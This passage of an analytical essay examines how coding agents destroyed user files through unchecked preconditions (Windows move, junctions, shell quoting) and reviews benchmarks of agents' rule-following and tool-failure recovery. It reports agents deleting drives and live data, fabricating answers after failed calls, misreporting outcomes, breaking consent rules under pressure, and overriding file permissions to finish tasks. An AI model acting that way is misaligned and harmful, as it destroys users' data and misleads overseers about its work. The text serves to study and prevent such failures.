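The misunderstanding wasted some of meirelon's time, but alfer-svg could have lost a live production volume. The attempts to remove the leftover volume included attaching it to a temporary service and then deleting that service, in a project that also contained the production volume, which had a similar name. Alfer-svg knew which was which and warned Railway not to touch the live one. An agent that has been told to remove a volume and keeps finding it in the list has the same reason to try stronger commands. Its tools may also give it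 a misleading report. An unofficial MCP server for Railway, whose code appears in Glama's *volume delete*, turns the API's `true` into the message "Volume deleted successfully".

The new `volumeDelete` is not a safe replacement for the old one under Liskov and Wing's rule, because it guarantees less. A script that deletes a volume to make room for another can now fail. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the plan's limit, and the customer could not shorten the wait. The delay is still justified, since it blocks a deployment for two days at most, while deleting a database immediately may destroy it permanently. Railway could avoid much of the confusion by changing the message. Meirelon suggested "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would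 have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

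## File commands, 2025 and 2026: moves and deletions that hit the wrong files

Coding agents also lose files on their users' computers, with commands such as `move` and `rmdir` that have hardly changed in decades. In the cases below, mostly from Windows, the agent intended a sensible operation, but the command's effect depended on a fact about the disk or the shell (the program that reads typed commands and runs them) that the agent had not checked.

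### When the destination folder is missing

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move the files from his Claude coding experiments to another folder, and nearly all of them disappeared. Gupta leads a product team at the security firm Cyware and, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, does not consider himself a developer.

The Windows `move` command treats its destination in one of two ways. If a folder of that name exists, the file goes inside it. If nothing of that name exists, the file moves and takes the name. Suppose an agent wants to put three notes in a folder called `archive`, but its attempt to create the folder has failed:

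```
work\
    notes\
        a.txt
        b.txt
        c.txt

(from inside notes)
move a.txt ..\archive     a.txt becomes a file called "archive"
move b.txt ..\archive     b.txt replaces it
move c.txt ..\archive     c.txt replaces that
```

Only the text of `c.txt` survives, although each call can report that it moved one file. The precondition is that `archive` exists and is a folder. The command's built-in help comes close to stating this. According to the help, a destination may include a new file name when the user moves a single file, but there is no warning that a missing folder's name will be treated as a new file name.

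The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page attributes Gupta's loss to this mechanism. On this account, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its moves overwrote all the files but one, which is the result the mechanism would produce. But the explanation is Gupta's reconstruction, published four days after the incident. He also posted a transcript, which the database's editors call "purported" in the Japanese version of the entry, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178*. A transcript is good evidence of the commands and of what the agent told him, but not of what happened on the disk. The agent's explanation, quoted under anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, was that creating the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". That conflicts with Gupta's version, in which the files were overwritten,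 because files in an unknown location might still be recoverable.

Whether `move` overwrites a file also depends on the shell. In `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell, `move` prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, except in a batch script. In PowerShell, the newer one, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`, which fails if the destination file already exists, unless the caller adds `-Force`. The second and third moves would then have failed, leaving `b.txt` and `c.txt` in `notes`. Gupta called his transcript a PowerShell conversation, so his explanation works only if Gemini CLI ran its commands in `cmd.exe` without a confirmation prompt.

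Running `dir ..\archive` before the first move would have shown that the folder was missing. Ending the destination with a backslash, as in `..\archive\`, avoids the need for a separate check, because the move then fails if the folder doesn't exist. The agent told Gupta that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. If that was true, it could move files to places it could not search. A harness that permits such moves should also let the agent list the destination.

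### Folders that lead somewhere else

A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder. A program that opens the junction sees the other folder's files as if they were inside it:

```
live\
    prices.csv
    .git\
mirror\
    old.csv
    data\        (a junction to live\)
```

A script that recursively deletes every file under `mirror` will reach `mirror\data\prices.csv`, which is another name for `live\prices.csv`, and delete the original. The script's precondition is that no folder under `mirror` leads outside it, or that the script can detect any that do.

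In September 2026 a developer reported that a script written by Claude Code had mishandled Windows junctions and deleted live files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and most of the work had gone well. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), gives the details. The developer had asked for an updated mirror of the project. An existing script could not update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions. The script ran for 103 seconds, and its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer took the other 48,218 to be live files. The agent's message, "Craig, stop and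 read this", came after the script had finished.

The deletions also damaged `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. As at PocketOS, the command that did the damage could also reach the means of recovery. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files that commands can reach, does not run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment. A sandbox might not have helped, since the lost files were in the project the agent was meant to work on.

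Antipov does not name the test that missed the junctions. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a failure to recognize certain symbolic links, a related kind of pointer. If the script was in Python, which is a guess, the test was most likely `os.path.islink`, which is documented as a test for symbolic links and returns false for a junction. Python added a separate `os.path.isjunction` in version 3.12. The documentation is accurate, but it helps only a programmer who already knows that Windows has two kinds of link. Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree, `shutil.rmtree`, has not emptied the targets of junctions since version 3.8, so a script that used it would probably have spared the live files.

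The cheap check is to print where each path really leads before deleting anything:

```
path found                  real location
mirror\old.csv              mirror\old.csv
mirror\data\prices.csv      live\prices.csv      outside the mirror
```

### Quotation marks that two shells read differently

Suppose a drive contains a folder of photos and a temporary folder that an agent wants to remove:

```
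D:\
    photos\
    work\
        tmp\
```

The agent is typing into PowerShell but wants to use `rmdir`, the older shell's command for removing folders, so it hands the command to `cmd.exe`. The path needs quotation marks inside a command that is already in quotation marks. In many programming languages, a backslash before the inner marks tells the computer that they are part of the text. The agent follows that convention:

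```
written:    cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\work\tmp\""
intended:   rmdir /s /q "D:\work\tmp"
received:   rmdir /s /q \ D:\work\tmp\
```

PowerShell escapes a quotation mark with a backtick and treats a backslash as an ordinary character. It therefore ends the quoted text at the second quotation mark and passes on a command whose first target is a lone backslash, which `cmd.exe` interprets as the root of the current drive. With the options `/s` and `/q`, the command deletes everything below the target without a confirmation prompt.

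Gizmochina (2026) and *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) describe a case from February 2026 in which a script written by OpenAI's Codex to remove Python's temporary `pycache` folders emptied the user's F: drive, including project files and Docker data. Both articles rely on one Reddit post. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a command of the same form, which Codex ran to try to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma`. The command ran for 14 seconds and left the workspace almost empty.

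The best evidence comes from Cursor, the code editor that PocketOS used. In June 2026 a user asked its agent to move a folder from the C: drive to D:. The agent moved it, then tried to remove the empty original. The user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, includes the exact command from Cursor's database, with backslashes before the inner quotation marks, and part of its output. The output runs to about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages for files such as those in `\PROGRA~1`, a short name for the Program Files folder. These paths start with a backslash and no drive letter, as one would expect if the target was a lone backslash. The user lost about 200 GB of data and had to reinstall Windows.

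Cursor's staff replied that they already knew about this behaviour. Six weeks later, *[Windows] Agent Shell* reported the same loss on a D: drive. The file system's journal recorded about 210,000 deletions in 40 seconds. Staff again confirmed that the quoting could turn the target into the root of the drive, and they still had no date for a fix.

The precondition is that the shell reading the command treats a backslash as the agent does. PowerShell's help on quoting gives the right character, but nothing in the description of `rmdir` would lead an agent to look there. The agent can test the quoting by replacing the deletion with `echo`, which only prints its arguments:

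```
cmd /c "echo \"D:\work\tmp\""
```

A stray backslash at the start of the output would reveal the problem. Herter recommends using only PowerShell's own commands, so that only PowerShell parses them.

Cursor's agent treated the July deletion as a failed clean-up, because the temporary folder still existed and the command had returned an error. The error messages listed files from all over the drive. In June, the agent did recognize the mistake. It noted in its reasoning that `rmdir` had deleted the root of `C:` because of a quoting problem, and then that the move had succeeded. The user found this note only later, while examining a backup of Cursor's data with another AI model.

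Similar problems occur in Linux shells. Docker's series of coding-agent "horror stories" describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced the unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home folder before `rm` ran. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, describes an August 2026 case in which a Windows user asked Codex to review old session files. One file contained the agent's own safety instructions, including an example of a destructive command. Bash, a Linux shell that also runs on Windows, executed that text, and the user lost the home folder.

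### Listing the targets first

In all these deletions, listing what the command would affect would have been more useful than rereading the command. The junction script's list would have had 55,550 entries, 48,218 of them outside the mirror. Even the total would have looked wrong to anyone who knew roughly how large the mirror was. `terraform plan` produces this kind of list for changes to cloud infrastructure.

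The program that will delete the files has to produce the list of files to delete. If the agent uses PowerShell to resolve the full path of `D:\work\tmp`, the result is correct, but `cmd.exe` still receives a backslash. The OpenAI forum report recommends resolving the final path, logging it, and refusing to continue if it is the root of a drive or the workspace itself. This works if the same program then deletes that path directly, without building a new command for another shell. A follow-up in the thread recommends also stopping if the target contains junctions or other links.

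For a move, the list has to include the destination. Gemini CLI had picked the right files, so a list of only those files would have looked correct.

A list of 55,550 files is too long to read, so a harness should count the entries by folder and show any that are outside the expected one. It should also ask for confirmation rarely. One participant in the June Cursor thread warned that users who have to confirm every command soon do so by reflex, and proposed requiring confirmation only for recursive and forced deletions. Cursor's existing checks missed the dangerous `rmdir` call. Its tool for deleting single files had asked the user for approval one step earlier, but `rmdir` ran without approval. Cursor also had an optional deletion guard, but staff said it mainly caught `rm`.

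A filter that reads only a command's text can also miss a harmful command that looks harmless. The July report's author wrote a script that blocks deletions of drive roots, but the faulty command names a temporary folder, so that rule alone might not have stopped it. The script also blocks a backslash directly before a closing quotation mark. That rule would have matched, but the author knew to include it because that pattern had already wiped a drive.

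### How far to trust the reports

In March 2026 a developer reported on GitHub that Claude Code was running `git reset --hard` on a project every ten minutes. This command makes the files match a saved version and discards any changes since. The developer had checked for Git processes ten times a second and found none running at the times of the resets, but a Git command can easily start and finish between two checks. A commenter found no code in Claude Code that ran such a reset and guessed that the developer had told the agent to synchronize the folder on a schedule. The developer eventually traced the resets to a separate, home-made tool on the same computer, which kept resetting the project folder to match a remote copy. Its unstated precondition was that nobody was working in the folder.

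The developer had described the damage correctly but blamed the wrong program. Another commenter noted that the developer could have tested the accusation by turning Claude Code off for ten minutes. Few people who report lost files can run such a test, because they would have to risk their files again.

The strongest evidence in these reports comes from records that neither the user nor the model wrote, including the command and output in Cursor's database, the file system's journal and the junction script's log. The explanations are weaker. The Codex report suggests that the target had become `.`, the current folder. The June report attributes the deletion to the way `cmd.exe` strips the outer quotation marks, while the July report attributes it to a trailing backslash and the fact that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. These differences affect the remedy, because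 leaving the folder first, as the July report suggests, would not change the fact that a lone backslash means the root of the drive.

Some reports contain little besides the model's own account. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, by Saw_Moe, mainly quotes an agent's admission that a deletion command "went rogue". That phrase doesn't explain what went wrong, and the admission, like the PocketOS agent's confession, is weak evidence of the cause.

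*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread from March 2026, collects more than a dozen reports, with losses of up to 700 GB. OpenAI's staff asked for prompts, logs and command histories, but the person who started the thread had lost the local logs and chat history in the deletion. Many posters had asked Codex to clean up, move or rename files, which is consistent with the quoting error but does not establish it. The first poster blamed the Codex app because Codex had never deleted anything when it ran inside Cursor. The Cursor reports of June and July show that such a record is weak evidence. A later poster believed that the deletion had infected a phone and colleagues' computers, but a simpler explanation is cloud storage, which copies deletions to every connected device.

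*Gemini CLI Bug Report* describes Gemini deleting a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" and suggests this was an attack on a competitor's product. This could be a separate incident, but it may well be a distorted version of Gupta's, in which the files also came from experiments with Claude. The source of the junction story can no longer be checked because the developer deleted the Reddit post, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of files lost.

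The AI Incident Database records such stories but does not investigate them as Lions's board investigated Ariane 5. Its entry on Gemini CLI has a date, a short summary worded with "reportedly" and "allegedly", the companies and people involved, links to Gupta's bug report and transcript, and one press report. Software assigned the entry's risk category, "lack of capability or robustness", which would fit almost every case in this section, whether the cause was a missing folder or a misread quotation mark. The editors also group similar incidents involving the same system as "variants" of the first one, so a hundred losses from the same quoting error could appear as a single incident.

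The number of entries therefore cannot give a failure rate, and neither can the forum threads. People post about lost drives rather than successful clean-ups, and nobody has published the number of uneventful runs. One poster in the Codex thread estimated a rate of about one destroyed folder a month, but that is one person's experience in a thread for people who had lost files. Measuring how often agents miss an error requires controlled tests, in which researchers also count the runs where nothing goes wrong.

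Vendors' collections have the same problem, and vendors also have a commercial motive. Docker sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, and its series selects cases that make isolation look necessary. Its account of a family-photo deletion puts the loss at between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes an agent that made a quoting error in a command while clearing a cache for an archive of historical inscriptions. The number of cases on such pages mostly reflects how many the vendor chose to include, but the pages are useful as leads because they often cite the original bug report, which may still contain the command.

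## WildAGTEval: a test of agents on awkward tool rules

Unlike incident reports, a benchmark can measure a failure rate, because its designers know which rules apply to each call. *Beyond Perfect APIs*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Amazon and three universities, introduces the benchmark WildAGTEval. It simulates the tools of a home assistant like Alexa and gives some of them rules that callers tend to get wrong.

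### How the difficulties got into the tools

The researchers wrote 86 working functions in seven domains, including smart-home devices, messaging, recipes and shopping. They linked two functions whenever the output of one could serve as input to the other, and each path through these links became a possible task. Watching a film, for example, takes `search_media`, `get_user_inventory` (to find the television), `power_on` and `play`. A language model combined these paths into 300 conversations, which require 3,525 tool calls in total. The researchers ran every conversation as a program to check that it worked, and people reviewed the ones that passed.

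They then added eight kinds of difficulty. For each kind, Claude-3.7-Sonnet rated how likely every function was to develop it in real use, and the researchers added it to the functions with the highest ratings. The model also wrote several concrete versions of each difficulty and picked the most convincing, and the researchers changed the code to match. `track_order` has two difficulties. Its documentation requires an order number made up of a carrier and a suffix, such as `UPS-345`, and the code rejects a number without a hyphen. The researchers can also switch on an error saying that tracking for this carrier is unavailable and the parcel may have moved to another carrier.

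This procedure produces plausible difficulties, but because it relies on a language model's ratings rather than a survey of real APIs, the benchmark can't show how common each difficulty is. Claude-3.7-Sonnet was also one of the ten models tested and may have had an advantage on scenarios it had written. Any advantage was uneven. Claude-3.7-Sonnet held up best when difficulties accumulated, but the format rules lowered its score more than any other model's, from 78.3% to 54.3%.

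### Which of them are unstated preconditions

| Difficulty | Example | Can the caller read the rule? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | An order number must look like `UPS-345` | Yes | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Similar-looking functions | `get_user_inventory` lists a user's devices, `get_device_inventory` lists warehouse stock | Yes | 48.0% → 43.4% |
| Required order | A light must be on before its colour can change | Yes | No comparison |
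| Missing details | A temperature has no unit | No | No comparison |
| Notices | A successful result also recommends other functions | No rule involved | 75.3% → 73.4% |
| Irrelevant content | Search results include sponsored entries | No rule involved | 59.8% → 47.0% |
| Feature limits | Message retrieval is "limited to recent history" | Only as a hint, after the call fails | 2.77 out of 5 |
| System failures | The database has run out of connections | Only after the call fails | 3.72 out of 5 |

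The temperature unit is the clearest unstated precondition, because nothing the agent reads specifies it. The feature limits are almost as clear an example, since an agent that asks for the last ten messages gets an error about "recent history" and has to work out that a smaller number might work. The formats and the required order are awkward but written down, so an agent that gets them wrong has failed to follow a stated rule.

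WildAGTEval didn't measure the effect of the missing unit. The basic system omits details and requires a certain order in every run, so there is no version without these features to compare against. The benchmark also rewards guessing. The paper treats inferring a sensible default as the desired response to a missing unit, which is reasonable for a thermostat but would be reckless for a spacecraft's thrusters. When the weather service has no data for the requested city, the scoring guide gives full marks for trying nearby cities and only three out of five for asking the user what to do. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent will stop when it lacks a fact.

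### What each difficulty cost

The percentages in the table are averages over ten models, including four versions of Claude, GPT-OSS-120B and three Qwen models. They show the share of conversation turns in which an agent made all the calls that mattered and no wrong ones. Extra lookups did not count against the agent. To save money, the researchers ran only 50 of the 300 conversations. Before each tested call, they gave the agent a correct history so that earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

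Irrelevant content lowered scores the most, by nearly 13 percentage points. In one example, a user asked for quick recipes and the agent listed eight, correctly leaving out the sponsored ones. When the user asked for the fifth and seventh, the agent fetched two sponsored recipes that it had never shown. Format rules lowered scores by about 8 points, similar-looking functions by nearly 5 and notices by about 2. A few scores did not change, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen32B did better with the notices than without them, although the paper states that every difficulty reduced every model's performance.

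The paper gives the damage from irrelevant content as 27.3%, which is not the usual percentage drop. The averages to two decimal places are 59.81 and 46.97:

```
(59.81 − 46.97) / 46.97 = 27.3%    divided by the lower score
(59.81 − 46.97) / 59.81 = 21.5%    divided by the starting score
```

A percentage drop is normally calculated from the starting value, which makes this one 21.5%. The paper's other three figures for this test also divide by the lower score. The error is smaller for smaller drops. For format rules, for example, the paper's 13.4% becomes 11.8%.

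In a second test, the researchers added the difficulties one after another and kept the agent's earlier calls, including its mistakes, in the conversation. The paper reports an average decline of 34.3% and a maximum of 63.2%, for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. If these percentages are also relative to the lower score, the declines are about 26% and 39% of the starting score, still much larger than the average decline from any single difficulty. A model's results on separate difficulties also did not predict how well it would handle several together. Claude-4-Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best average in the first test, but its performance fell more sharply in the second than that result suggested.

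Even with the four switchable difficulties turned off, the agents averaged only 61.9%. Some of the remaining failures presumably come from the required order and the missing details, but the published comparisons can't separate these failures from ordinary mistakes.

### The light that has to be on first

The best evidence on required order comes from the smart-light tool mentioned earlier. The instructions tell the agent to check that a light is on before changing its colour, and to switch it on if necessary. When a user asks for an orange bathroom light, the agent should look up the light, call `power_on` and then call `color_set`. In the paper's example, the agent calls `color_set` straight after the lookup, and the call fails.

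In the conversations that needed a `power_on` call, Claude-4-Sonnet made it 68.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 89.5%. Both models therefore usually made the call, although the paper describes agents as consistently leaving it out. The percentages would fit 13 and 17 out of 19 conversations, which is too few to rank the two models. The rule is also conditional, so in some cases an agent may have remembered the rule but wrongly believed that the light was on.

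Nobody ran the same conversations without the sentence stating the rule, so it is unclear how much that sentence helped. It may have helped a lot, since an agent with no reason to suspect the rule would probably skip the step more often. But even with the rule documented, GPT-OSS-120B missed the step in roughly one conversation in ten, and Claude-4-Sonnet in roughly three in ten. If the omissions are independent, GPT-OSS-120B is more likely than not to miss the step at least once over seven such conversations, and Claude-4-Sonnet over two. Writing preconditions down is worthwhile, but it can't be the only protection where a single omission destroys data.

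The amount of other text may explain part of this, since the tool documentation was about 34,000 tokens long and the instructions for using it added about 19,000. A small distraction also seemed to matter. When the result of setting a temperature included a notice recommending the brightness function, and the user later asked for a dimmer light, agents tended to call that function without first calling `power_on`. In the conversations with such a notice, the accuracy of Claude-4-Sonnet with extended reasoning fell from 50% to 12.5%, though the figures suggest that there were only about eight such conversations.

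Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this more directly in *Aegis*, analysing 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of work and marking the first step that went wrong in each. In many runs, the agent already had the information it needed but misused it. With GPT-4.1, such errors made up 75% of failures on airline bookings, 88% on retail orders and 60% on file operations. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for a failed step, such as a list of times to average, it consistently got the answer right. It could also apply the airline's rules correctly in isolation. They concluded that the crowded context caused these errors, not a lack of ability.

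In the medical records tasks, by contrast, the agents mostly lacked information. The records tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often worked from it without realizing it was partial. The later steps had an unstated precondition, which was that the history be complete, and nothing told the agent that it wasn't. When the researchers made the tool report how many records existed and how many it had returned, GPT-4.1's failures to find the necessary data fell from ten to zero in 30 tasks, although four tasks then ran out of tokens or turns. On the airline tasks, they built the booking rules into the tools, and the number of failures from broken rules stayed at three. The counts are small, but they suggest that missing information can be much easier to fix than a rule the agent has and misapplies. A tool that refuses a forbidden booking can prevent the damage,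 but the agent may still fail to complete the task.

### Do newer agents follow the rules they have read?

In tests from late 2026, agents still broke rules they had been given. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents broke documented rules 1,016 times, and in 99.1% of those cases the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arrange care for patients and have a written guide on when they need consent. They opened the guide in 76% of runs but still often broke its rules. Seven of the hardest scenarios each contain one permission that almost every agent misses. Agents achieved everything the patient wanted in 52 runs of these scenarios, but broke a rule in all 52. Successful runs that broke a rule took longer than those that broke none (80 steps against 56), so the agents do not seem to have broken rules to save effort.

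*Concordat* (2026) tests customer-service agents that must get a clear yes before they change anything. With cooperative simulated customers, a Claude Haiku model followed the rule on all 50 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on all 20 tasks of a partial run. Under pressure, the Haiku model broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. Agents that follow a rule in calm tests may therefore break it when a customer is impatient, and Opus 5.5's result with cooperative customers is little evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

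Whether anyone notices a broken precondition depends on the tool. `color_set` fails when the light is off, so a careful agent can read the error, switch on the light and try again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts tools that enforce their own rules with "policy-permissive" ones that check little more than the form of the call. An airline's cancellation tool may confirm that a booking exists, then cancel it and return an ordinary success message even if the fare rules forbid the cancellation. The `prune` tool from the earlier example behaves the same way.

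An agent can skip a required check and still get the correct result by luck. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts these "near misses", in which an agent passes a task but changes data without first looking up something the policy requires. For a plain ReAct agent, near misses made up 25.4% of the data-changing calls in successful airline runs and 47.6% in successful retail runs. A benchmark that compares only the final database with the expected one scores these runs as fully correct. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the sequence of calls. In its purchasing example, an agent must check whether a monitor is in stock before it does anything else with the request.

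### Tools that depend on each other and on a changing world

Albayaydh and colleagues found that current models are good at choosing a single function but do much worse when they have to track state over several turns. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this on a larger scale than WildAGTEval, two of them with newer models.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 production MCP servers instead of simulated tools. Nearly all the tasks need at least two servers, and in most of them later calls depend on earlier results. The best model, Muse Spark, passed 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed only 6.9% to malformed parameters and 63.3% to errors of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or combining results wrongly. This supports the view that producing well-formed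 calls is no longer the main problem. But the benchmark grades only the facts in the final answer, so it would not detect damage an agent caused while reaching a correct answer.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does check what agents change. It simulates a phone with twelve apps whose contents change while the agent works, for instance when a friend replies with a new meeting time. It compares every change the agent makes with a correct solution, including the order of changes that depend on each other. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 69.2% on tasks that mainly required a long series of changes, but 40.4% on those where it had to adapt to new events. It scored zero on tasks with deadlines because the simulated clock kept running while it reasoned, and 34.4% when the researchers stopped the clock during reasoning. A precondition can thus expire while the agent is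 reasoning about it. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but any agent that takes time to decide faces the same problem.

The third benchmark, ToolMaze, tests how agents handle a wrong result from an earlier call. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks from 270 simulated tools. Each task is a graph in which some calls need the output of others. In some runs, one tool returned a correctly structured result with false content, such as a negative stock count. The next call was then well formed, but its precondition did not hold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked and about 6% when one returned false content.

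The researchers also tried a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and explained how to recover. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 25–28% of the tasks with false content, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, completed 34–43%, up from 7–9%. A general warning can help even if it does not identify the faulty tool, but it left most of these tasks unsolved. Larger models may not close the gap soon. Among the six open-weight models tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks, but only 5 points in the rate of recovery from faults.

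## Fault-injection tests: what agents do after a tool call fails

A broken precondition often first shows up as an error, an empty result or a success message that is untrue. The damage then depends on the agent's next step. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a summary of March's sales to `reports/march.csv` and then delete the raw data, but the folder `reports` does not exist:

```
write_file("reports/march.csv", summary)
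    error: no such folder: reports

an agent that checks              an agent that assumes
    creates reports                   deletes raw/march.csv
    writes the summary again          reports that the summary is saved
    reads it back
    deletes raw/march.csv
    reports that the summary is saved
```

Both agents give the user the same report, but the second has deleted the raw data without saving a summary. The tool returned an error in this case. If it had caught the error internally and returned "ok", only reading the file back would have revealed the problem. The losses that Anuraag Gupta reported with Gemini CLI also began with a missing folder.

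In fault-injection tests, researchers deliberately make a chosen tool call fail and record what the agent does next. WildAGTEval includes a few such failures and scores the agent's response on a five-point scale. Some newer tests instead compare the agent's answer with a known one.

### RetryRealistic

The most realistic of these tests, RetryRealistic, comes from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) and is built from working components. Its eight tools read files, write files, list folders, check whether a file exists, run shell commands, query a database, send web requests and do arithmetic. The files have real permissions, so an agent that tries to open a locked file gets the operating system's own permission error. The databases are real SQLite files, a local server answers the web requests, and the shell accepts only 24 commands.

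Each of the 30 tasks takes at least two to seven tool calls and has a known answer and a second route to it. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and a retry has a 50% chance of success. Refused permission, a missing login, a missing file, a failed command, corrupted output and partial output are permanent. Four models completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault:

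| Model | Correct answer | Open failure | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| All | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

A fabricated answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In an open failure, the agent usually reports that the data were unavailable, but sometimes it produces no answer. Claude Haiku found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate does not show how it behaves when it fails.

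The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the operating system refused permission, agents failed openly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. In one such run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. "Fabricated" is slightly harsh here, because the sum was right for the rows the agent had. But that sum equals total revenue only if the table is complete, and this precondition was unstated.

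The researchers made the same call fail in three ways to separate the effect of the failure itself from the effect of what the call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The share of open failures hardly changed, while correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with a refusal. The drop in fabricated answers was therefore mostly matched by a rise in correct ones, presumably because agents tried the second route after a refusal.

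Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for an agent's habit of accepting bad data on first contact and building on it. With partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs. Across the permanent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This difference doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because partial data doesn't count as a visible failure, so most partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group.

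The test normally stops agents from changing file permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The benchmark counts this as recovery, but on a company's server somebody may have locked the file deliberately. The PocketOS agent also got past an obstacle with access that nobody had given it for the task.

### Why grade against known answers

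The researchers tried having two Claude models label the behaviour in each of 216 runs, for instance as a retry loop, a drift away from the task or a fabrication. The models chose the same label for 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) When the same models compared each final answer with the known one and classified it as correct, fabricated or an open failure, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

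The behaviour labels probably overlap too much, since one run can loop, drift and then fabricate. Comparing two numbers, such as 32,000 and 48,750, leaves less room for interpretation. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, but this is less likely when both are given the correct answer. However, like MCP-Atlas, the method misses any harm the agent does while reaching a correct answer.

### A second model as checker

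Kaynar and colleagues also added a Monitor, which combines a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. After an error appears, Sonnet reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the answer's values appear in any tool output and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. Sonnet then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

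An early version asked the model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. These gains cannot all be attributed to checking, because Sonnet is stronger than any of the agents and its instructions include a recovery strategy for most of the injected faults. With Claude Haiku, fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

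The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never triggered, because no error appeared. The code checks could catch little either, since a total of 32,000 does follow from the rows the agent received. As with Mars Climate Orbiter's acceptance test, a useful check needs evidence unaffected by the original error, such as a separate count of the rows.

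Using a second model is also expensive. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a reviewer model that examines each call before it runs. On ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the reviewer raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance, and made runs cost about six times as much. The paper's own method uses ordinary code to compare results with patterns from normal runs, such as prices always being positive, and attaches a note to suspicious results. It raised completion by 15 points and cost 7% more.

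### The same error, delivered differently

Even an explicit error can lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers kept the task, the error text and the wording of the advice constant, and ran the models on software that always gives the same output for the same input. Any difference in the next action therefore came from where the text was placed in the conversation.

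Their scenarios had three kinds of error. After a temporary error, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable one, it should call again with the value that the error message names. After a permanent one, it should stop and tell the user. The researchers wrote one sentence of advice for each kind and compared these forms of delivery:

- the error alone, in the tool's result, as agents normally receive it
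- the same result with the advice at the end
- a note with the error and the advice added to the user's request, with the failed call deleted from the conversation
- the same note in a new user message after the failed call, which stays in the conversation

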